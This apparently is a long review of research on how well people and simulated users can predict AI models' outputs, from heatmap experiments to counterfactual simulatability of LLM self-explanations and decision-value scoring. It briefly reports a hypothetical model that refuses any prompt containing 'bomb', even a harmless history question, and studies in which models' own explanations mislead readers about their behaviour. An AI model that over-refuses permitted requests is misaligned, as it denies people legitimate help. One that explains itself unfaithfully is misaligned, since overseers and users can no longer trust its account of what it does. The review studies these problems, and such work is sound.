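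The first model was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow. It was wrong on half of the examples, so knowing the animals did not help. After three rounds, people who had seen heatmaps from a method called Grad-CAM guessed right 84% of the time, against 63% without explanations. Three of the six methods helped significantly with this model and three with a model that classified leaves, but only SmoothGrad helped significantly with both. None helped with a model that confused kit foxes with red foxes. People shown the irrelevant heatmaps scored slightly below the baseline in two datasets and slightly above it in the third.

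The heatmaps that scored as most faithful on a common deletion metric were not the most useful. Colin and colleagues suspect that heatmaps fail when the important parts of two classes look alike, because a heatmap can show that the ears matter but not what about them matters.

Utility is hard to compare between datasets because its maximum depends on the baseline. Across the three rounds, people without explanations guessed correctly an average of about 62% of the time for the huskies and wolves and 75% for the leaves, so the highest possible values were 1.62 and 1.33. Occlusion scored 1.22 on the animals, and a method called Saliency scored 1.13 on the leaves. But Saliency achieved 39% of the possible improvement over the baseline, compared with 35% for Occlusion.

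Earlier results were similarly mixed. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes one study in which none of five explanations clearly helped people predict a text classifier's output, and another in which heatmaps did not help them predict a model's answers to questions about pictures.

### A task that people cannot solve on their own

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the task-solving confound in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by inventing a task. Participants saw a jagged curve and guessed whether an AI would assign it to class A or class B. The class depended on whether one short stretch contained an added peak or an added valley, but the rest of the curve had peaks and valleys of similar size. A heatmap indicated where to look.

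The heatmap could stay visible during the test because its position was independent of the class, so it gave information about the prediction only when combined with the curve. There was no trained model, and the "AI" always followed the rule, so Baer and colleagues knew the correct explanation exactly and could shift the heatmap to cover 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the correct stretch.

Each of 200 participants saw one level of correctness. They made 20 guesses with feedback and then 20 without, and only the second set counted.

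| Overlap with the right stretch | Average share of correct guesses | People who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

More accurate explanations helped, but not evenly. The difference between 100% and 85% accuracy was inconclusive, and a drop from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference because people were already close to chance. Every group had a heatmap, so the experiment does not show how people would have done without one.

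The average for the fully correct explanations also combines two groups. Of 51 people, 23 guessed right at least 80% of the time, while many others stayed near 50%. An entropy score therefore depends on whether it is calculated from everyone's pooled guesses or for each person and then averaged. If those 23 were right 90% of the time and the other 28 were right 52% of the time, the overall accuracy would be 69%, as observed. Pooling the guesses would give a mutual information of 0.11 bits, but averaging the individual values would give 0.24 bits.

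Not all participants who guessed well described the rule correctly. Of the 23 who succeeded, 12 named the peaks and valleys, 9 described something else and 2 described no pattern. A high score is therefore weak evidence that someone can say how a model works, though some participants may have learned the pattern without being able to put it into words.

Asking people whether they understand a model does not reliably show whether they can anticipate it. With 55% overlap, 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group guessed barely better than chance. Hase and Bansal likewise found no evidence that people guessed better after explanations they rated highly.

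Some recent experiments still have the older problems. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants could see the explanation while they guessed a model's output for a text. They could have done well by classifying the texts themselves, since the models were 80% to 90% accurate on them, or by reading the prediction off the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) at least includes a baseline, because people guess both before and after they see explanations.

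These tests direct people's attention to the model, but most users have a decision to make. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of experiments with heatmaps, notes that prediction tasks and decision tasks can give different results. It still considers predicting the AI informative for developers and for people who evaluate the safety of image-recognition systems.

### Accuracy, surprise or speed

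The share of correct guesses is the easiest score to understand, and it penalises people who are reliably wrong. But it can be high just because one output is very common, as with the 10-flag filter, and it doesn't account for how confident people are in their guesses.

If participants state probabilities, average surprise, or log-loss, takes their confidence into account, so three people who all guess right 80% of the time can have very different scores.

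| Stated confidence in each guess | Correct guesses | Average surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% for half of the cases and 65% for the rest, both accurate | 80% | 0.61 |
| 80% every time | 80% | 0.72 |
| 99% every time | 80% | 1.34 |

The first person scores best because they know which predictions are uncertain, and the third scores worst because they are overconfident. This score suits users who have to decide when to check a model's output, provided they can express their confidence as a probability.

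Measuring bits per second takes speed into account, which makes sense for a company that pays people by the hour to label data. But it can also reward haste. Someone who provides 0.2 bits in three seconds has a higher rate than someone who provides 0.5 bits in ten seconds, but a patient would probably rather have the second person check a diagnosis. The rate also falls when the texts get longer, even if people understand the model equally well. Reporting the information and the time separately avoids this problem.

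Average surprise is also easier than H(ŷ|g) to estimate for one person. By the standard of 32 data points for each combination of guess and output, a test with two outputs needs about 128 guesses per person to estimate the entropy by counting. Baer and colleagues collected 20. Stated probabilities avoid the bias of counting because the person commits to them before learning the outcome, but 20 answers still give only a rough estimate.

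## Measuring predictability when the model writes text

In most of these tests the model had only a few possible outputs, so a guess was either right or wrong. A language model can answer one question in thousands of ways, and hardly anyone could guess its exact words. Most of that variety doesn't matter to the user, so the tester must first decide what the user should be able to predict, such as a yes-or-no answer, a refusal, an action or the general meaning of a reply.

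### When two texts count as one outcome

Suppose customers ask a shop's chatbot whether they can return an item. Chatbot A always says yes, but in 16 equally common wordings, such as "Yes, you have 30 days" and "You can send it back within 30 days". Chatbot B uses only two sentences, "Yes, you can" and "No, you can't", each half the time, and customers can't predict which one they will get.

| Chatbot | Entropy of the exact text (bits) | Entropy of the answer (bits) | Entropy of the wording, given the answer (bits) |
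|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Scored on its exact text, A looks far less predictable than B, although every customer can foresee A's answer. If t is the text and ŷ is the outcome that matters, then

H(t|u) = H(ŷ|u) + H(t|ŷ,u),

because the text determines the outcome. The last term is uncertainty about wording, and the tester should leave it out.

The result depends on how the tester groups the texts. Merging two outcomes never raises the entropy, and putting every reply in one group makes it zero. If "you have 30 days" and "you have 14 days" both count as yes, a customer on day 20 could be surprised by the deadline, and the score wouldn't reflect it. The tester should therefore fix the groups before seeing the replies and use the same groups for every model being compared.

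An outcome can also be predictable but bad. *Self-CTRL* gives the example of a model that refuses a prompt if and only if it contains the word "bomb". Anyone who knows this rule can predict every refusal, but the model would also refuse a history student's harmless question if it contained the word.

Language models also differ from the earlier classifiers in that their output is usually partly random. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different answers, and different explanations of them, when it receives the same input twice. Even an observer who knows everything about the prompt and the model is therefore left with some uncertainty about the outcome.

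In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) deal with this by drawing 30 responses to each prompt and recording how often a specified behaviour occurs. In one case, they asked Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, to explain a program containing a function with parameters named "max" and "min". It gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the error in only 1 of 30. If these are the true rates, no explanation could reduce an observer's uncertainty about whether the next response will contain the error below 0.57 bits for the original prompt and 0.21 bits for the edited one.

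### Inferring answers from a model's own explanation

Language models can also explain their answers in words, and these explanations often sound convincing. GPT-4, for example, wrote that a bacon sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca because people in Morocco rarely eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but when asked, GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find there.

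The example comes from Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, who were the first to test free-form explanations for what they call counterfactual simulatability. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer. It either reasons step by step before answering (chain of thought) or justifies the answer afterwards (post-hoc).
2. A language model writes related questions on which the explanation seems to bear.
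3. A person reads the original question, the answer and the explanation, and infers what the model would answer to each related question. If the explanation doesn't settle a question, the person says so, and the tester drops that question.
4. The model answers the remaining questions, and the tester compares its answers with the person's inferences.

Precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the two agree. Generality is one minus the average similarity between pairs of those questions, so it is high if the explanation applies to very different cases. "All birds can fly" is a more general explanation than "eagles can fly", but it is imprecise if the model's answer is that penguins can't fly.

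Neither precision nor generality measures how many questions the explanation left open. If the explanation implied answers to only two of ten questions, and the model gave both of those answers, precision would be 1. Generality could also be high if the two questions had little in common.

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and on choosing which of two replies people would prefer. For StrategyQA, they generated ten related questions per explanation, and three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged each question. The workers could infer the model's answer from the explanation for about 59% of the questions. Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4, with little difference between chain-of-thought and post-hoc explanations. On the preference task, GPT-4 did the judging instead of the workers,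 and precision was 85% to 86% for GPT-3.5 and 92% to 93% for GPT-4.

To check the measure, Chen and colleagues took questions the models had answered correctly and made the models justify the wrong answer instead. Precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the measure does respond to bad explanations. But precision barely correlated with people's ratings of an explanation's factual correctness and coherence (about 0.02), while different people's ratings correlated with each other at about 0.38. Training models to give explanations that people like may therefore not make the models more predictable.

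The main weakness of these figures is the lack of a baseline from people who saw only the original question and answer, so we can't tell how much of the roughly 80% is due to the explanation.

### Summaries and medical advice

The answers in those tests were still short choices. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, extended the method to news summaries and medical suggestions by predicting what information the output would contain instead of its exact text. They split each explanation into small units of information, such as "mention the key event" or "the patient should see a specialist". A related article or patient question counts only if it contains everything the explanation refers to. Precision is the share of the expected units that appear in the model's output.

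With GPT-4 Turbo and human annotators, precision was 0.81 to 0.89 for summaries and 0.51 to 0.59 for medical suggestions. Generality was about 0.5 for summaries and 0.20 to 0.26 for medical suggestions. Each combination of task and explanation type involved only 15 explanations, with three related inputs each. A larger run used GPT-4 Turbo as the annotator and covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B. In that run, precision was 0.66 to 0.93 for summaries and 0.46 to 0.66 for medical suggestions.

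Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models explain themselves better on tasks that depend on skill than on those that depend on knowledge. But they prompted the models to keep explanations of summaries abstract and to tie explanations of medical suggestions to the patient's details, which alone would produce much of the difference in generality. The lack of a baseline also matters more here, because most readers expect a summary to mention the key event even without an explanation, and a long summary that included nearly everything would score very well. The method also worked less well on the medical task, where GPT-4 Turbo split only 57% of the explanations correctly, compared with 96% for the news.

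### Adding a baseline

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured how much explanations add to predictability. They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. A typical question describes a patient and asks whether they have heart disease. The related question describes another patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two features, so the researchers didn't need a language model to invent cases.

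Five other language models acted as predictors. Each saw the original question, the model's answer and the related question, and predicted the answer to the related question, once without the explanation and once with it. If A₀ and A₁ are the shares of correct predictions without and with the explanation, the score is

normalised simulatability gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers.

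| Explained model | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

All 18 models had a positive gain on average, but the improvement is modest in bits. If yes and no were equally common and predictors mistook yes for no as often as no for yes, GPT-5.2's explanations would lower the uncertainty about its answer from 0.85 to 0.68 bits. The gain ranged from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. On the moral dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions worse.

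Randomness in the models' answers explains only part of the shortfall. Mayne and colleagues calculated that a predictor who always knew the most likely answer would reach a normalised gain of 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, but the actual gains were about 35% for both models.

A gain does not show that a model has special knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues also gave the predictors explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer to the original question. Self-explanations did better in every family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain, so the other models' explanations provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit. Part of that benefit may be that any explanation makes the predictor less likely to expect a change that doesn't happen. Without explanations, the predictors often made this mistake. When the answer stayed the same,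 Qwen 3 32B predicted a change in 39% of cases without explanations and 20% with them.

Some explanations lead readers to predict the wrong behavior. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. With the sexes swapped, it swerved into the men. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. By this definition, 7.7% of GPT-5.2's explanations and 15.1% of Qwen 3 0.6B's were highly misleading. The label is too strong for some of them, because the definition doesn't require any predictor to have been right before reading the explanation.

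Explanations drawn from a model's internal activity have done less well in a harder test. Karvonen and colleagues used an automated search to find unexpected behaviours, mostly in response to real users' prompts, and checked which edits to the prompt changed them. An edit counted as changing a behaviour if it moved the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by at most 15. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original exchange and judged whether an edit would change the behaviour. It could consult one of three tools that translate a model's internal activations into words or labelled features. None of the tools improved its predictions for Qwen3-8B or Gemma 3 27B, and the result was the same with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor.

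The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never contained a statement that one caused the other. One tool produced an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Karvonen and colleagues had better results when they trained models on the outcomes of such experiments. The models became better at predicting how edits would change their own behaviour, including on kinds of prompts not covered in training.

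### How many bits a written rationale adds

*REV* (2022) scores a written rationale by the information it contains rather than by correct guesses, and is designed to give no credit for restating the answer. It compares the rationale R with a vacuous rationale B, which leads to the answer without giving a reason. If the question is whether penguins can fly, B might be "Penguins cannot fly" and R might be "A penguin's flippers are too small to lift its weight".

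One trained language model estimates the probability of the answer Y from B alone, and another estimates it from B and R together. The score for one example is

REV = log₂ p(Y|B,R) − log₂ p(Y|B),

and the average over many examples is a conditional form of V-information, which counts only what a chosen family of predictors can extract.

Suppose the probability of "no" is 0.5 before reading anything, 0.90 after reading B, and 0.99 after reading both texts. Relative to the initial 0.5, the two texts together provide 0.99 bits of information. B provides 0.85 bits by restating the answer, and the reason adds only 0.14.

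Subtracting B in this way removes the leaked answer, but it works only if the reader still has doubts after seeing the answer in B. If the reader were certain, p(Y|B) would be 1 and no rationale could score above zero. Replacing the reader with a better one could therefore push all the scores towards zero without any change in the rationales.

An alternative is to delete the words that give the answer away, but other words can still hint at it. For example, deleting "cannot fly" from a text about penguins doesn't help if "flightless" remains.

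*RORA* (2024) builds on the same conditional framework, which lets the tester condition on any prior knowledge. That knowledge could in principle include a user signal, so that a rationale's score would reflect only what is new to a particular user.

*Socratic Reasoning Improves Positive Text Rewriting* (2024) applies REV to the task of rewriting a negative thought in a more positive way. Each rationale is a series of questions and answers that leads to the rewritten thought. These rationales had positive scores on all three datasets. However, REV uses the probability of the exact text, so a rationale can score well by containing phrases that reappear in the output. The scores therefore include uncertainty about wording, which the choice of an outcome was meant to exclude.

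REV also applies only to a single answer that the tester already has. A rationale could score well on the bacon sandwich and still lead every reader to expect the wrong answer about pork belly, so REV complements counterfactual simulatability but can't replace it.

### Language models as simulated users

Most of these studies save time and money by using a language model in place of a person. Hase and Bansal's students made about 2,000 guesses in total, while each of the three open-weight predictors used by Mayne and colleagues made about 122,000. This substitution is useful only if the model's guesses resemble those of real users.

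The favourable evidence comes mostly from tasks with strict rules. Cohen's kappa measures agreement, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. When Chen and colleagues asked whether an explanation implied an answer to a StrategyQA question, kappa was 0.49 between GPT-4 and people, 0.50 between people, and 0.34 between GPT-3.5 and people. On the preference task, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but both values were below 0.3. For summaries, Limpijankit and colleagues report 0.61 between GPT-4 Turbo and people and 0.54 between people. For medical suggestions, the values were 0.65 and 0.74. Their annotators only had to check whether a text contained a piece of information.

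Agreement between a language model's predictions and people's is much weaker when people are free to guess. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to variations on StrategyQA questions. A language model made the same predictions as the volunteers about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Explanations also appeared to help the volunteers much less than the simulated users. The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that chance could easily produce with 700 questions in each phase. The simulated users' accuracy rose by an average of about 31 percentage points with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 with GPT-4.1.

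Much of this gap is due to scoring. The simulated users could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, whereas the volunteers always had to choose. For questions with extra facts added, GPT-4's chain-of-thought explanations raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 60% to 82%. But GPT-3.5 Turbo also attempted 95% of the questions instead of 67%, and its accuracy on those it attempted fell from 89% to 86%. If it had tossed a coin instead of declining, its accuracy would have risen from about 77% to 84%. The volunteers' accuracy on these questions rose from 76% to 82%.

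The volunteers' confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale, but their overall accuracy barely changed, so the explanations probably made them overconfident. A simulated user's share of correct guesses would not show this overconfidence.

A simulated user may also predict a model well because the two make similar mistakes. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* used language models to predict the outputs of ordinary text classifiers, on balanced tests where always giving the true label would score 50%. Simulators that were given only the task and the class names scored over 70% on several datasets, so they matched at least 40% of the classifiers' errors. Telling them explicitly to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

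Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class_1" prevents this shortcut but creates another. The researchers tried a fake explanation that only revealed which class each label stood for, and it beat every genuine concept-based method. They recommend including such a fake explanation in any test with hidden names, and using several simulators.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a simulated user with the same architecture as the model it predicts. The score is the gain in accuracy over a copy trained without explanations, so the effect of any behavior the simulated user shares with the model partly cancels out. But the gain still measures what that architecture can learn from an explanation, and a person may learn more or less.

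### Why the simulator's strength matters

A stronger simulator often makes an explanation look less useful because it needs the explanation less. In Mayne and colleagues' experiment, explanations raised Qwen 3 32B's accuracy as a predictor from 65.0% to 76.9%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4% to 84.2%. Dividing by the possible improvement doesn't remove the difference, since the normalised gains are 34% and 23%. (Gemini 3 Flash made about 20,000 predictions, far fewer than Qwen, so the two did not face identical sets of questions.)

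A more able simulator can also benefit more from an explanation, because it has to understand the explanation to use it. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* reports that explanations gave small gains to Qwen 3.5 9B, Gemma 4 12B and Phi-4, but not to Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers suspect that limited ability was part of the reason. An explanation full of technical terms might help a strong simulator but be useless to a patient.

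A simulated gain depends on both the explanation and the simulator. Anyone who reports such a gain should name the simulator, give its accuracy with and without the explanation, and check a sample of its guesses against those of the intended users.

### Where people expect language models to succeed

Someone deciding whether to use a language model often cares more about whether it will be right than about what it will say. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how people form this expectation. The researchers collected 19,000 examples of how people judged where else a model would succeed after seeing it get something right or wrong. The examples covered 79 tasks from two standard benchmarks. People generalised in consistent ways, and language-processing methods could predict their judgements.

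The models didn't always match those expectations. Vafa and colleagues found that more capable models, such as GPT-4, can do worse than weaker ones on the questions people choose to give them, especially when mistakes have serious consequences. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and both the models and people's experience of them have changed since.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Out of 100 questions, people might trust a strong model with 80, of which it gets 72 right, and a weak model with 20, of which it gets 19 right. If each correct answer earns 1 point and each mistake loses 10, the strong model scores −8 and the weak model scores 9. If people could tell which 8 questions the strong model would get wrong, they could withhold those and it would score 72.

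## What a good score does and does not show

A low conditional entropy, or a high share of correct guesses, is evidence that a particular user can predict a particular model's outputs. The score alone does not show that the user understands why the model gives those outputs, that the user will make better decisions with it, or that the model is better than one with a worse score, though people often draw these conclusions.

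### Right predictions for the wrong reason

Suppose a bank's model approves a loan based only on whether the applicant's income is above a threshold. Half of the applicants live in the postcode Hillside, where 98% earn more than the threshold, and half in Riverside, where only 2% do. An adviser who sees the postcodes but not the incomes concludes that the model approves applicants from Hillside and refuses those from Riverside. She guesses right 98% of the time, and H(ŷ|u) is 0.14 bits, compared with 1 bit for someone who doesn't know the postcode.

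A colleague who knows the real rule and sees the incomes has an entropy of zero, which is almost the same as the adviser's score. But the adviser would tell a refused applicant from Riverside to move house, which would not help.

Now a large employer opens an office in Riverside, and half of the applicants from there earn more than the threshold. The model has not changed, but the adviser's guesses are right only 74% of the time, and H(ŷ|u) rises to 0.57 bits. If she still expects the model to approve 2% of Riverside applicants, her average surprise is 1.49 bits. Her colleague still predicts every decision correctly.

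Models can fail in a similar way. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would get less of the treatment that had kept them alive, and the predictions would no longer be accurate.

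Someone who defends prediction as the test of understanding could reply that the adviser's test was too easy. If two people made the same predictions for every possible applicant, nobody could show that only one of them understood the model. The tester should therefore look for cases where a true and a false account of the model lead to different predictions. In this example, the tester can change the postcode on an application and leave the income alone. The adviser expects a different decision, but the model gives the same one. If the tester pairs every income equally often with both postcodes, the adviser is right only half the time, and H(ŷ|u) is 1 bit.

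This reply largely succeeds, but it applies to a harder test than the usual one. Zhang and colleagues average the surprise over data points as they naturally occur. At first, only 2% of applicants had an income that was unusual for their postcode, so a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of including none of them. Altered inputs solve this only if the tester thinks of altering the right feature, and 30 yes-or-no features have over a billion possible combinations. Two programs can also give the same output for every input but calculate it differently. Nobody can tell them apart with a prediction test, which is a problem for a developer who is about to edit one of them, though not for an applicant.

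### Predicting the model and making good decisions

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides the best-known evidence on whether predictability improves decisions. It reports four pre-registered experiments in which 3,800 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a linear regression. Participants could see eight features of each flat. The model used either two of them (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and the researchers either showed its weights or presented it as a black box. For typical flats, all four versions gave the same prediction after rounding, so any difference in participants' behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

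In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. The last two flats had too many bathrooms for their size. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

The table converts the published test statistics into approximate effect sizes, in standard deviations across participants.

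| Comparison | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 (lower prices) | Experiment 3 (own estimate first) | Experiment 4 (two features only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the model's prediction: clear two-feature version against the other three | 0.9 better | 1.0 better | Not tested | Not tested |
| Following the model on typical flats: clear two-feature against black-box eight-feature version | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference | Not tested |
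| Correcting the price of the three-bathroom flat: clear against black-box versions | 0.2 worse | 0.3 worse | No significant difference | 0.4 worse, or no significant difference with a warning |

People could anticipate the clear two-feature model's predictions much better, but they did not follow them more closely, although copying them for typical flats would have made their own estimates more accurate. They were also less likely to correct the model's large mistake. On typical flats, people found the version with eight visible weights the hardest to predict, and their own price estimates were the least accurate when they used it.

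Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the missed mistakes. The visible weights may have distracted people from the odd layout. People who could predict the model had also just written down its inflated price, which may have influenced their own estimate. People with a black box wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the layout, so they guessed a lower price, which may have given them a better starting point for their own estimate.

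The fourth experiment removed the guessing step, and people with the clear model still did worse, so writing down the inflated price can't fully explain this. A message pointing out the unusual layout removed the difference. These results concern laypeople, house prices and one kind of model. Experts might have noticed the layout without help.

Later studies confirm that how well people predict an AI's answers can differ from how well they catch its mistakes. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) used photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether each meal's fat content was above a given level. One kind of explanation showed similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised. When people guessed the AI's answer, they were right 64% of the time with either kind. Other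 participants judged the fat content themselves. When the AI was wrong, they were right 63% of the time with similar meals and 48% with ingredients.

The guessing task was not a very good test of predictability, because participants also saw the true fat content. The AI was right about 75% of the meals, so someone who always guessed that the AI was right would have beaten the average participant. Explanations helped overall in the decision task, raising accuracy from 68% to 74%.

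Examples had a less favourable effect in an experiment with 274 people, reported in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024). They appeared to make the AI's outputs easier to predict, but people who saw them relied more on its incorrect advice. It is therefore hard to know in advance whether a given kind of explanation will help people catch the AI's mistakes.

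Whether explanations help people work with an AI may depend on whether people find out when they were wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies that compared people working with an AI to whichever of the two did better alone. When people got explanations but no feedback on the correct answers, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. When they got both explanations and feedback, the combination did better by 0.30, but the 95% interval, from −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero. No study had varied the feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. Feedback also has to cover the right cases. Participants in the first house-price experiment saw the actual prices of ten flats during training, but all ten had ordinary layouts, so they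 got no feedback on unusual ones.

### Whether a better model must be less predictable

A user cannot predict every output of a model that is more accurate than she is. Suppose a doctor can diagnose at most 80% of cases correctly with the information she has, while a model gets 95% right. If she could predict every output, she could give the model's answers as her own and also be right 95% of the time, which is above her 80% limit.

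By the same reasoning, she must misjudge the model's output in at least 15% of cases. Whenever her guess at the output is a wrong diagnosis, either the model has made the same mistake or she has misjudged its output. Her guesses are wrong diagnoses in at least 20% of cases, and the model is wrong in only 5%. The entropy of a yes-or-no output, in bits, is at least twice the probability of the less likely answer, so H(ŷ|u) is at least 0.30 bits. If a developer used EERM to reduce this entropy to 0.10 bits, she would misjudge the model in at most 5% of cases, so the model could be at most 85% accurate.

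Information theory sets a related limit. The amount that a prediction adds to what the user already knows about the true label y is

I(y;ŷ|u) = H(ŷ|u) − H(ŷ|u,y) ≤ H(ŷ|u).

A model with a conditional entropy of zero therefore gives an ideal observer no new information about the patient. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, likewise value an AI's advice by what it adds to the user's own information. In their mathematical model, overlap between the two can make the user's decisions worse. If a doctor and an AI rely on the same blood test, and she takes the AI's advice as independent confirmation, she counts the test twice, and a weak AI can then leave her making worse decisions than she would without it.

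High entropy doesn't show skill either, since a model that picks its output by coin toss has 1 bit of entropy. The limits imply only that very low entropy is a bad sign if the model was supposed to capture more than its user knows.

The usual reply is that an explanation can make a model more predictable without changing the model. The house-price experiments support this, because showing people the two weights greatly improved their guesses while the predictions stayed the same. The limit for the doctor still holds, but her own accuracy can rise above 80% if she learns some of the patterns the model uses from an explanation.

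Something similar happened in a pilot for the third house-price experiment. People who had seen the clear two-feature model gave price estimates closer to its predictions even before they saw those predictions, probably because they had learned its weights, including the one that overvalued bathrooms.

H(ŷ|u) doesn't reflect any of this, because it leaves out the explanation. A developer who relies on explanations should report H(ŷ|u,e), with precautions against leakage. Even with explanations, users won't be able to predict some skilled behavior. For example, nobody can foresee every move of a chess program that plays far better than they do, although they can safely predict that it will win.

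### Scoring an explanation by the decisions it improves

The main alternative to measuring predictability is to measure decisions directly. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) value an explanation by how much it improves the expected result of a specified decision. The evaluator has to state the possible actions, the unknown facts that matter, a score for each combination of action and facts, and how often those facts occur together with the available information.

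One of their examples is a doctor deciding whether to perform a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and not doing one scores 0.5 either way. Suppose 40 of 100 patients have the disease. The available information divides the 100 into a high-risk group of 50, of whom 35 have the disease, and a low-risk group of 50, of whom 5 have it.

| Decision-maker | Biopsies | Biopsied patients with the disease | Average score per patient |
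|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal, without any information about the patients | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Doctors without the explanation | 50 | 26 | 0.51 |
| Doctors with the explanation | 50 | 32 | 0.57 |
| Ideal, with all the information | 50 | 35 | 0.60 |

Guo and colleagues derive three quantities from figures like these. Better use of the information could add at most 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. The doctors already achieve 0.01 of that, which leaves 0.09 for an explanation to add. The explanation actually adds 0.57 − 0.51 = 0.06, two thirds of what it could have added.

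The result depends heavily on the scores. If leaving a patient alone is worth 0.75, a biopsy isn't justified even for the high-risk group, which has a 70% chance of disease, so the information has no value for this decision. The explanation still raises the doctors' average score by 0.06, but they would do better by performing no biopsies.

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from the patient's data and the prediction can't help an ideal decision-maker who already has both. They conclude that anyone who expects explanations to help is assuming that people don't make full use of the information they have. This result also means that an explanation can be valuable without making the model more predictable. A warning that the model is unreliable for patients over 80 might prevent several mistakes, but it wouldn't help a doctor predict any of the model's outputs.

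Researchers applied the method to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, and highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words raised it by 7 points, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Much of the gain may therefore not have come from the explanation's content. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and no explanation improved accuracy by more than about 1 point. The explanations added almost no useful information to what people's own decisions already reflected, which the experimenters could have found out before showing anyone an explanation.

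People can also leave most of the available information unused. In a task analysed in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), an AI's predictions contained about 65% of the possible information value, and people's own decisions contained about 15%. With the AI's help, people's decisions reached only 30%. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) suggests designing explanations to draw attention to signals that the AI used and people missed.

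The entropy approach agrees with the decision approach when the user's only task is to forecast the model. Amin and colleagues consider a decision in which someone states a probability for a yes-or-no fact, and the penalty is the surprise at the true answer. They show that the value of a signal is then its mutual information with that fact. If the fact is the model's own output, the value of an explanation to a user who already has u is I(e;ŷ|u), which is Jung and Nardelli's measure.

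| Measure | What the evaluator has to know | What the evaluator can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional entropy | The predictions and a user signal for each data point | True labels, a stated decision |
| Simulatability test | The predictions and people's guesses | A stated decision |
| Decision value | The actions, the true facts, a score for each outcome, and people's decisions with and without the explanation | People's guesses at the output |

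The decision approach needs the most information, and its results apply only to the decision being studied. When people cannot agree on the scores, Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the value for a range of scoring rules and reporting the lowest. Like the entropy score, the decision value is unreliable when every case in the data is unique, so Guo and colleagues group similar cases first and check the result on held-out data.

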